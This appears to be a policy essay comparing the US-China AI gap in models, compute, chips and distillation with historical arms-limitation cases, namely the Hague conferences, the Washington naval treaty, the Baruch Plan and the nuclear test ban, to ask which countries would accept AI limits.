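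The gap is wider in some fields, and it tends to be wider on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in a September test of visual and spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months on private ones, compared with four to six on public ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

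| Comparison | Date | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average | Large margins of error on individual scores |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | Run by one of the competing governments |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 or 6 months | Depends on what counts as level |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Covers one field |
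| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Uses one index and one model |

All these comparisons leave out most of the models that companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that American companies may have reached a given level well before they released a model at that level. If an American company keeps its best model internal for four months and a Chinese company does so for one, a public gap of three months is a real gap of six. The real gap could also be smaller than the public one, since Anthropic says Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models proprietary. A government negotiating limits on training would need to know about internal models on both sides, but it can only ask its own companies.

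### Why some reports find almost no gap

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 says the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), it found that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. By Epoch AI's measure, however, every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American.

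Rogelberg (2026) notes that the Stanford report uses Arena scores, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little. If the leader's rating were 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in ordinary conversation, but the leader could still be several months ahead on difficult technical work, where CAISI found the largest differences.

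### Chips and electricity

The American lead is much larger in compute. Analysts compare chips in H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. This ignores differences in memory, networking and software, which affect how much of the peak speed a developer can use.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100 equivalents in November 2026, which implies roughly 1.2 million at Colossus 2. Epoch AI uses satellite images to see when buildings are finished and their cooling fans are running. It estimates the site's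 power from the cooling equipment and its computing capacity from information about Huawei's chips.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. It also found that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would by then have about 3% of the largest site's capacity. But this compares single sites, and a country can spread its chips over many.

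Chip production is a broader measure. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Anthropic cites a similar analysis that puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. One of Huawei's main constraints is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Chinese production of this memory to grow quickly, but Nvidia would still have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. Together, those figures would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output.

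The gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between the two companies, because Chinese developers also use American chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, five times China's 15%. The dataset relies on public information, so it would miss secret or unreported systems. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports an estimate that they will rent the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

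China is in a stronger position on electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's boom in power generation could help it narrow the gap. But Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so China has to use some of that extra power just to get the same amount of computation. Epoch AI expects the power supply at Horinger to double by early 2028, while computing capacity there rises by only about three-quarters. Plentiful power can make up for this inefficiency, but not for a shortage of chips.

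### What export controls have done to the lead

Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, mainly because American export controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of increasing production. But the United States has not consistently tightened its controls. Since December 2025 it has allowed some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory.

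The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that a hypothetical sale of three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute implies a total of about two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the sale would have more than doubled China's stock. American trade policy could therefore change the gap in compute more than many treaties would.

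A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI, another Chinese company, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may not do so until 2027.

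If Moonshot's models continued to arrive 64 days behind the frontier, with six months between releases, the lag would grow to about eight months before the next release. With a year between releases, it would grow to about 14 months, unless another Chinese company released something better in the meantime. That would give the United States the kind of lead Anthropic hopes for in 2028, without a treaty. However, these delays are forecasts that anonymous sources made a week after the rule took effect, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier controls.

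### How much of China's progress comes from copying

Distillation has become common in Chinese industry. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The method lets a developer pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times. It can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but it cannot reproduce everything the larger model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

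People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The US government wants to stop distillation, and Chinese developers have reason to play it down.

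Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with 3.3×10²⁵ operations. Nine months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved a higher score with about an eighth as much computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, nine months of ordinary progress would have cut it by a factor of only about 2.3. DeepSeek's reduction was more than three times as large, which roughly suggests that it did more than wait for general progress. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could unusually good engineering or an error in any of the estimates.

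One of The Business Times' sources said that improved safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for Z.AI's delay. But the new chip rule arrived in the same month as the crackdown on distillation, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

Published research also helps China catch up, but the United States benefits from it too. China publishes more AI research than any other country, according to Rogelberg, and American developers can read it and study Chinese open-weight models. If American companies stopped publishing, they would slow China by an unknown amount and might lose access to Chinese work if China did the same.

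Someone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would obtain the whole model at once and could run it without repeating the training. Released Chinese models have persistently lagged behind American ones, which suggests that no Chinese company is openly selling a stolen copy of the latest American model. The lag does not rule out secret use by a government, or theft of the methods behind a model. No public estimate seems to separate the contributions of distillation, published research and theft. Gan's simulation combines them in a single rate of diffusion.

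### Which country a limit would favour

China is ahead on some measures. Rogelberg reports that it leads in the number of AI patents and in industrial robot installations. Robot installations measure how automated factories are, not how intelligent their robots are, but a country with many automated factories has more places to use a new model. The United States leads in influential patents, according to Business Today. Caixin Global (2026) reports that American developers produced 50 notable models to China's 30 and that the United States attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment.

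China may also be better placed to spread AI cheaply. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Beijing is encouraging distillation partly to make AI affordable for manufacturers, many of which do not need the most capable model.

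These differences affect what each country would give up under a treaty. A limit on training would stop the United States where it is strongest, while China could continue putting existing models into factories. An American negotiator might therefore see the limit as a concession to China, while a Chinese negotiator might rightly object that it would keep China's models permanently behind.

If a treaty set the same limit on data-centre electricity for both countries, the United States would get more computation because its chips are more efficient, and China could not make up the difference by building more power stations. But an equal cap on total compute would favour China. China would probably have more to lose from a treaty restricting military robots, because of its manufacturing strength.

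Finke notes that countries' incentives to sign may be sensitive to the size of the capability gap. They also depend on how large each government believes the gap is. If American officials accepted the Stanford figure, they would see little lead in models to protect, though they could still refuse a cap on compute. Chinese officials would expect to lose little from a freeze on models if they believed the 3% figure in China Daily, but would expect it to lock in a serious disadvantage if they accepted CAISI's estimate of eight months.

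## Naval and artillery limits, 1898 to 1936: a laggard's freeze and a leader's bargain

Long before AI, governments that led in armaments had to decide whether to accept limits on them. At The Hague in 1899, Russia, which was falling behind, proposed a freeze on armaments, and the countries ahead of it refused. At Washington in 1921, the United States proposed naval limits even though it could expect to have the world's strongest navy, and Britain, which still had the strongest, accepted them.

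### Russia's proposal at The Hague

In August 1898, the Russian foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, invited the other powers to a conference in the name of Tsar Nicholas II. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, notes that many people expected the conference to promote disarmament, but that the Russians only wanted to freeze armaments, without reducing existing forces or upsetting the balance of power.

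Russia had a practical reason for wanting an arms freeze. Armies were replacing their field guns with quick-firing artillery, which fired many more rounds a minute. The Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907) repeats a report from St Petersburg that Germany and France had finished this expensive change by Easter 1898, while Russia and Austria-Hungary still had to pay for it. The report overstates Germany's position, because France had just adopted a gun that made the new German one look outdated, but Russia was behind both. Its war minister, General Alexei Kuropatkin, first wanted an agreement with Austria-Hungary that neither would buy the new guns. A history quoted by Econlib mainly credits the finance minister, Sergei Witte, with turning this into an appeal to every power.

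In the invitation, Russia complained that governments were spending hundreds of millions on weapons that the next discovery would make worthless. The speeches with which the American president and secretary of state opened the Washington talks quote this passage with approval (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). In 1898, pacifists welcomed the idea but realists doubted the tsar's motives, according to EBSCO's *First Hague Peace Conference*. A freeze would have let Russia postpone an expense that its rivals had already paid. France, though Russia's ally, also disliked any agreement that seemed to confirm its loss of Alsace-Lorraine to Germany.

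At the conference, Russia asked for a five-year freeze on army sizes and military budgets, excluding colonial troops, and a three-year freeze on naval budgets. On 26 June 1899 the German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, attacked the plan as unnecessary. The Spectator reported that he denied that armaments were crushing the nations and called military service a patriotic duty. He said Germany had never been more prosperous, so its army could hardly be ruining it. He also objected that troop numbers measured strength poorly because they left out factors such as railways and length of service. A committee of military experts, with only the Russian dissenting, concluded that the powers could not fix troop numbers without also regulating the other elements of defence, which every country organised differently.

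Germany had reason to refuse the freeze even though it would have kept Germany ahead. Germany could easily afford to keep arming, unlike Russia, so it could expect its lead to grow if nobody signed. A freeze on troop numbers would also have left Russia free to build railways that brought its troops to the German border faster. This is the clearest case of leading countries rejecting a follower's proposal, and it fits the premise that a treaty can hurt a leader by stopping its lead from growing.

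Germany's lead did not grow in the long run. Russia bought quick-firing guns anyway, and by 1914 German generals feared that the Russian army would soon outgrow theirs. That doesn't show that Germany should have signed, since a five-year freeze would have run out in 1904.

Britain, which led at sea, was more open to limits in principle. In March 1899 the minister for the navy, George Goschen, told Parliament that Britain would cut back its shipbuilding if the other naval powers did the same, but none accepted. At The Hague, the British objected most strongly to losing a weapon they already used. Major-General Sir John Ardagh defended expanding "dum-dum" bullets by arguing that ordinary small-calibre ones did not stop attackers in colonial wars. Britain and the United States were the only countries to vote against banning expanding bullets.

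The ban passed anyway. Scientific Russia's *29 июля 1899 года в Гааге завершилась I Конференция* lists it with two others, on asphyxiating gases and on dropping projectiles from balloons. Most governments gave up little by accepting those two, because gas shells and bombing from the air were still largely untried and the balloon ban lasted only five years. The conference merely resolved that general limits on armaments were "extremely desirable". Germany opposed even discussing such limits at the second Hague conference in 1907, which passed a similar resolution.

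### Present lead and expected lead

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan began to compete in capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength. In 1916 the United States had started a programme to build 16 of these ships. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" (The National Interest, *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*).

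Which country led depended on the date. A country's present lead is the one it has today, and its expected lead is the one it would have later without a treaty. The table gives both for 1921. It combines the ships each country later kept, taken from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), with the new ships on which it had already begun to spend money. It leaves out old ships due to be scrapped and eight more that Japan had only planned.

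| Country | Capital ships kept, in tons | With the new ships finished, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 580,000 | 752,000 |
| United States | 501,000 | 1,119,000 |
| Japan | 301,000 | 557,000 |

Britain led at the time, with 16% more tonnage than the United States, but the United States was expected to overtake it. If the United States had finished its building programme, it would have had about one and a half times Britain's tonnage.

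On 12 November 1921, the first day of the conference, Hughes astonished the delegates by naming the ships that each navy should give up. The United States would scrap 15 unfinished capital ships, on which it had spent over $330 million, and 15 old ones. These came to 845,740 tons, compared with 583,375 for Britain and 448,928 for Japan. None of the three navies would start another capital ship for ten years, after which they would replace their ships in the ratio 5:5:3. The final treaty set the limits at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

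Hughes based the ratio on existing fleets because he thought demands would never stop rising if each country argued from its own needs. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, calls this a "stop now, as is" approach. The ratio gave the United States slightly more than its present strength justified, but much less than it could expect to have later.

The expected lead was less secure than the table suggests, because Congress had to pay for it. Harding took office wanting a big navy, but Senator William Borah's resolution calling for a naval conference passed by overwhelming majorities. Two senators in the American delegation, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, told fellow delegate Elihu Root that Congress would never fund the navy's plans for a large fleet and fortified Pacific bases. Washington therefore gave up little by signing the treaty, since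 Congress might not have funded the lead anyway.

Other governments could not count on that. The United States had the world's largest economy, and Harding told a friendly journalist that if they refused to agree and it came to a race, "the United States is going to go to it". Lodge expected them to refuse, which would have let the administration blame them and ask Congress for the ships again. Goldstein and Salib recommend this kind of bargaining with China.

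### Why Britain accepted parity

The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, once said he would "pawn his shirt" rather than let the Americans dominate the seas, and his admirals felt the same way. Yet in December 1920 he warned colleagues that entering a naval building race with the United States would be their biggest decision since going to war in 1914. Britain would be competing against the greatest resources in the world, and it owed the United States large war debts. In 1921 Britain's economy shrank by 9.7%.

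Most historians explain the decision by this shortage of money. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), a study of the Cabinet and Admiralty records, adds that ministers had lost confidence in the battleship. They had seen what German submarines did in 1917, and some expected submarines and aircraft to make large surface ships obsolete. The admirals thought they could deal with both threats. The two explanations reinforce each other, because a Cabinet that doubted whether battleships would decide the next war had less reason to borrow money to stay ahead in them.

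The Admiralty accepted the cuts but opposed the ten-year halt in building. Admiral David Beatty argued that shipyards and armour factories would close during the halt, and that each country would then have to rebuild them in a rush. He preferred slow, steady construction. Lloyd George replied that he would sooner subsidise the idle factories. He valued the halt because it would stop new ships from making existing fleets obsolete, a particular advantage for a country whose lead consisted of older ships. *David Lloyd George and the American Naval Challenge* (Maurer, 2021) credits him with preventing an arms race by overruling his experts.

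On 1 November 1921 the British Cabinet also tried to strengthen its bargaining position by authorising its chief delegate, Arthur Balfour, to use a "paper programme" of ships. The idea came from Winston Churchill, who said he had used the tactic successfully with Germany before the war. After Hughes's speech, Britain had little need for it. Britain kept its freedom to fortify Singapore and won permission to build two new battleships despite the halt.

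Parity looks like a large concession compared with Britain's position in 1921, but it was a gain over the position Britain could expect around 1925. The premise that a treaty would shrink the lead was true of the lead Britain held in 1921, but that lead was going to disappear anyway, and the treaty stopped the decline at parity.

### Japan's ratio and the decoded telegrams

Japanese naval planners thought they needed a fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one. Japan's delegation, led by the navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, asked for a ratio of 10:7 instead of Hughes's 10:6. But Japan could not afford to hold out for long. Its naval budget had grown more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921 and took almost a third of national spending. Katō also knew that Japan could end up with less than 60% in a race. As the table shows, Japan would have had about half the American tonnage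 once the new ships were finished. It could have done better only by also building the eight further ships it had planned.

Hughes had another advantage because the Black Chamber, a secret American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley, was reading telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November it intercepted instructions that set out Japan's fallback positions in order. Katō should press for 10:7 and then settle for 10:6.5. If that failed, he could accept 10:6, provided Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers agreed not to strengthen their Pacific defences. He should avoid Hughes's original offer if possible, and avoid any clash with the United States and Britain.

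Japan ended up with the third of these four positions. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a short history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the telegrams helped the negotiators push Japan to its minimum. Markle thinks they mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided, and points out that the American ambassador in Tokyo was also reporting that the Japanese government would give way. Markle's reading seems more likely, since Hughes had insisted on 10:6 from the first day. He learned from the telegrams that he could safely keep insisting, and that the concession Japan wanted most was on Pacific bases.

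Hughes gave up little at home by agreeing that the United States would not build new fortifications on Guam or in the Philippines, because Congress would not have paid for the bases, but the military effect was larger. In *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (Teaching American History), an American critic calculated that Japan could now take Guam and most of the Philippines within about a fortnight of the start of a war, and that the American fleet would then need about three years to win back a base in the region. He concluded that the argument over whether the tonnage ratio should be 10:6 or 10:7 had been a distraction. Japan was much stronger in the western Pacific, even though the United States led it by five to three in total tonnage.

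His complaint shows how a leader can keep its lead in whatever a treaty counts while losing it where it matters. It also helps explain why Japan agreed to an inferior fleet. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, but Japan's example suggests that a follower may accept that position if the terms make it secure in its own region.

### From battleships to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each be allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000, with separate limits on submarines. France regarded submarines as a cheap way to defend its coasts and rejected the low limits the others wanted. Britain, which depended on imported food, insisted on having as many cruisers and anti-submarine ships as it needed to protect its trade. The treaty therefore restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons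 and eight-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build.

Competition moved to cruisers within a few years, and the maximum size allowed became the standard one. The powers met again at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927. Szudarek's *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* describes how the United States wanted equality with Britain in every class of warship. Britain wanted many light cruisers for its trade routes, while the Americans preferred fewer, heavier ones, and the conference failed.

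They reached agreement in London in April 1930. The treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, postponed the replacement of old capital ships until after 1936. It also limited the number of heavy cruisers, which the Washington treaty had not done, to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan got equality in submarines. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

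Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio since 1922, and the London treaty made them angrier. They came to believe the treaties kept Japan from having the navy it deserved. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. In February of that year, rebel soldiers had murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the Washington agreement as prime minister and later resisted higher military spending as finance minister.

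The limits on capital ships lasted almost 15 years, until Japan openly withdrew. Japan had not been entirely honest before then. Some of its heavy cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit, and it designed the *Yamato*-class battleships in secret. But it laid down the first of these only in November 1937, after the limits had expired, and the ship entered service in December 1941. The United States and Britain therefore had seven years from Japan's notice of withdrawal until its first new battleship was in service.

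Even when a treaty allows a country to stay ahead, the country still has to pay to do so. The United States did not build up to its treaty limits, although Hughes had said that it must in order to keep its relative strength. He later blamed this failure for the trouble at subsequent conferences.

In December 1941, Japanese aircraft at Pearl Harbor attacked the same battleships that diplomats had bargained over in 1921. Lloyd George's doubts about the battleship had been well founded. If Britain had spent heavily to keep its lead in battleships, much of the money would have gone to the wrong weapon. Nobody could have been sure of this at the time, but a government that refuses a treaty to protect its lead in a technology is betting that the technology will still be decisive when the government needs it.

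### How far ships resemble AI

Battleships were unusually easy to limit because they took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, and a navy could not hide a finished one for long. The Washington treaty therefore needed no inspectors, which mattered because the British had decided beforehand to refuse close technical inspection of their warships. Each country reported the size of its new capital ships and the dates on which it started and finished them. The weakness of this system was that observers could not easily check a ship's weight, as the oversized Japanese cruisers show.

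AI chips are also countable, but like aircraft they have ordinary commercial uses. Hughes left naval aircraft out of his proposal because countries could readily adapt commercial planes for military use. The treaty limited aircraft carriers but not planes, and naval aviation then advanced faster than anything the treaty did limit. A cap on training compute could have a similar effect by moving competition into algorithms and data, where Finke expects progress to continue. Unlike additional cruisers, which did not make the existing battleships any stronger, a better algorithm makes every permitted chip more useful.

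Copying eroded a naval lead less than it erodes a lead in AI, because a rival navy that copied a battleship's design still had to find the steel, shipyards and money to build it. Two years' notice also suited a weapon that took four years to build, whereas in Gan's simulation an AI agreement breaks down once the leader has less than about seven months to respond to cheating.

Governments had a financial reason to sign the naval treaty. Battleships earned no revenue, so all three countries saved money by not building more, and would have done so even if they had thought the ships harmless. Frontier AI does earn revenue, and its developers would lose some of it under a slowdown. The main gain from an AI treaty would be safety, and the naval cases cannot show how much that gain should count, because battleships could not escape their owners' control.

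These cases offer more guidance on which countries want a freeze. Russia proposed one in 1898 because it expected to fall further behind, and Britain accepted one in 1921 because it expected to lose its lead. Germany refused because it expected to keep gaining. On compute, the United States today looks more like Germany than Britain, since it is far ahead of China and Epoch AI projects that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia. If that trend continues, the United States has little reason to sign a treaty to protect its lead. Its lead in models is only a few months and may not grow, and a government that expected to lose that lead would have the same reason as Britain to agree to limits early. After 1945, the United States turned down limits on multiple warheads, missile defence and cyber weapons while it was ahead, but it also proposed several limits while ahead.

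## Limits the United States proposed while ahead: atomic control, test bans and biological weapons

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. In 1958 it began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, after carrying out more than twice as many as the Soviet Union. In 1969 it abandoned an advanced biological weapons programme, and three years later it signed a treaty banning such weapons. Some of the officials who supported these limits thought a limit was the best way to keep the American lead.

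### The atomic monopoly

American officials disagreed about how long their atomic monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime science, expected a lead of no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, usually said 20 years. He thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and he was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply.

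In September 1945 Henry Stimson wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the Soviet Union might take anywhere from four to 20 years to get the bomb. He thought the date mattered less than whether the Soviet Union would be a willing partner by then. He asked how long the United States could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority".

In the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), a State Department committee and its advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. They did not believe that inspectors alone could stop governments from misusing nuclear plants. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be too far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

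The financier Bernard Baruch turned this into the official American proposal and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Baruch said that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed more than words to reassure it.

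Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. Once the authority had built plants around the world, he estimated, a government that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The United States would have given up a lead of several years for a warning of about one year, which helps explain why he insisted on swift punishment.

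Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order of events. The table compares the two plans as summarized in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI and other new technologies.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other resources | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
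| American bombs | Disposed of at a late stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Control | An international authority runs dangerous plants and inspects others | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Punishment | No veto | National laws set the penalties, and the veto remains |

Each plan put most of the early risk on the other side. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned a great deal and then stopped the process with little harm to itself. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, made the same complaint to President Harry Truman in July. He said the Soviet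 Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

In August Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If both countries had signed at the end of 1946, the United States could have kept bombs until the end of 1951, more than two years after the first Soviet test. Stalin would have had to halt a programme that was close to success and trust the Americans to finish disarming later.

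### Whether the offer was sincere

The delegation's private discussions contain evidence for both sides of this dispute. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) describe a conversation between Baruch's team and military representatives on 22 August. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs. John Hancock, one of Baruch's colleagues, said the delegation did not intend to compromise on its basic principles. Groves wanted to conduct the talks so that, if the Russians refused, the world would support whatever the United States did next.

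But Hancock also told the officers that the United States could not decide alone when to dispose of the bombs, and that the treaty would have to specify the conditions. Another colleague, Ferdinand Eberstadt, suggested that the Americans might first hold the bombs in trust, then pass them to a United Nations force, and finally see them destroyed. Officials who wanted only propaganda would have had little reason to work through these details in private.

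Their military advisers were more cautious. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, advised Baruch against any limit on bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection had proved effective. He expected the bomb to be useful in negotiating those treaties.

In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the people behind the plan differed in their commitment to it. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers seem to have believed in international control. Baruch's team would accept it only if the United States made no substantial concessions, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the country to stay ahead for decades. Truman was interested at first but had given up by mid-1946. The offer was therefore probably sincere, but the government had little objection to a refusal.

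The Soviet leadership was no more willing. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had criticised the Soviet plan for lacking it. He may still not have wanted an agreement. Gromyko wrote 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

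At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and close to when Bush and Conant had predicted.

Washington had hoped for a system that kept the bomb from its rivals or, failing that, the world's support. It got the support and lost nothing by negotiating, since it kept making bombs throughout. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would not have produced an agreement, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. Such inspections could have revealed Soviet plants to an enemy considering an attack. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the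 United States lost little by refusing to compromise, though the officials who refused could not have known that.

Their confidence rested partly on overestimating the lead. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that the United States had 196 atomic bombs, when it had about seven. Secrecy kept the true number from almost everyone, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. A government could similarly misjudge a lead in AI because companies have models they haven't released.

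The Americans also considered stopping bomb production as a gesture of good faith. *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) discusses a secret memorandum in which Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, argued against it. Tolman expected the Soviet Union to reply that production was continuing in secret or that the Americans already had enough bombs, and he thought that resuming production later would damage international relations. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause AI research before negotiating has a similar problem, because a pause that China cannot check may not persuade China. But Wellerstein notes that the United States had no assembled bombs through 1947, so a halt in bomb production would hardly have weakened it if it had continued to make the nuclear material.

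Zaidi and Dafoe themselves describe three limits to the comparison with AI. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas companies lead in AI. The destruction of two cities had shown the world what nuclear weapons could do, while the dangers of AI are harder to picture. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. All three differences make a leader in AI less likely to accept control than the United States was in 1946.

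### A test ban to preserve a lead

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and fallout from tests had alarmed people around the world. In April President Dwight Eisenhower's scientific advisers told him that stopping tests would preserve for several years a technical advantage that the United States would otherwise lose. The United States had tested more warheads than the Soviet Union and had a wider range of small, efficient ones. A country cannot be sure that a new type of warhead works without exploding one, so a ban would in effect freeze warhead design.

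Lewis Strauss, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicist Edward Teller disagreed. They wanted to develop smaller warheads, weapons that produced less fallout, and warheads that could destroy incoming missiles. They also expected the Soviet Union to test in secret while the United States kept its word. They thought the American lead lay in its laboratories' ability to keep inventing, and that a ban would waste it.

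Eisenhower offered to suspend tests while the two governments negotiated. In the summer of 1958, a conference of experts from East and West had concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect most explosions down to a few kilotons. For underground explosions, the American experts had relied largely on one small test in Nevada. More tests that autumn showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In 1959, American scientists calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

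Washington therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. At first it asked for about 20 visits a year, but by early 1963 it had come down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspections as a cover for spying and offered no more than three. Even this small gap was hard to close because American negotiators doubted that the Senate would accept fewer than seven, and Khrushchev believed that the Americans had already hinted that three would be enough.

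The suspension of tests had meanwhile ended badly for the United States. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. One of them, at around 50 megatons, was the largest man-made explosion ever. The resumption broke no treaty, because none was in force, and Eisenhower had said at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume. But the Soviet Union had gained an advantage by preparing in secret. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to start a new series in the atmosphere. A country that paused AI development while ahead would face the same danger if it was slow to restart.

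### The compromise of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave President John F. Kennedy a strong reason to reach an agreement. Finke cites Kennedy's estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and suggests that such beliefs make governments more willing to accept intrusive verification. But the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of inspections. In July 1963 they instead agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and to allow them underground.

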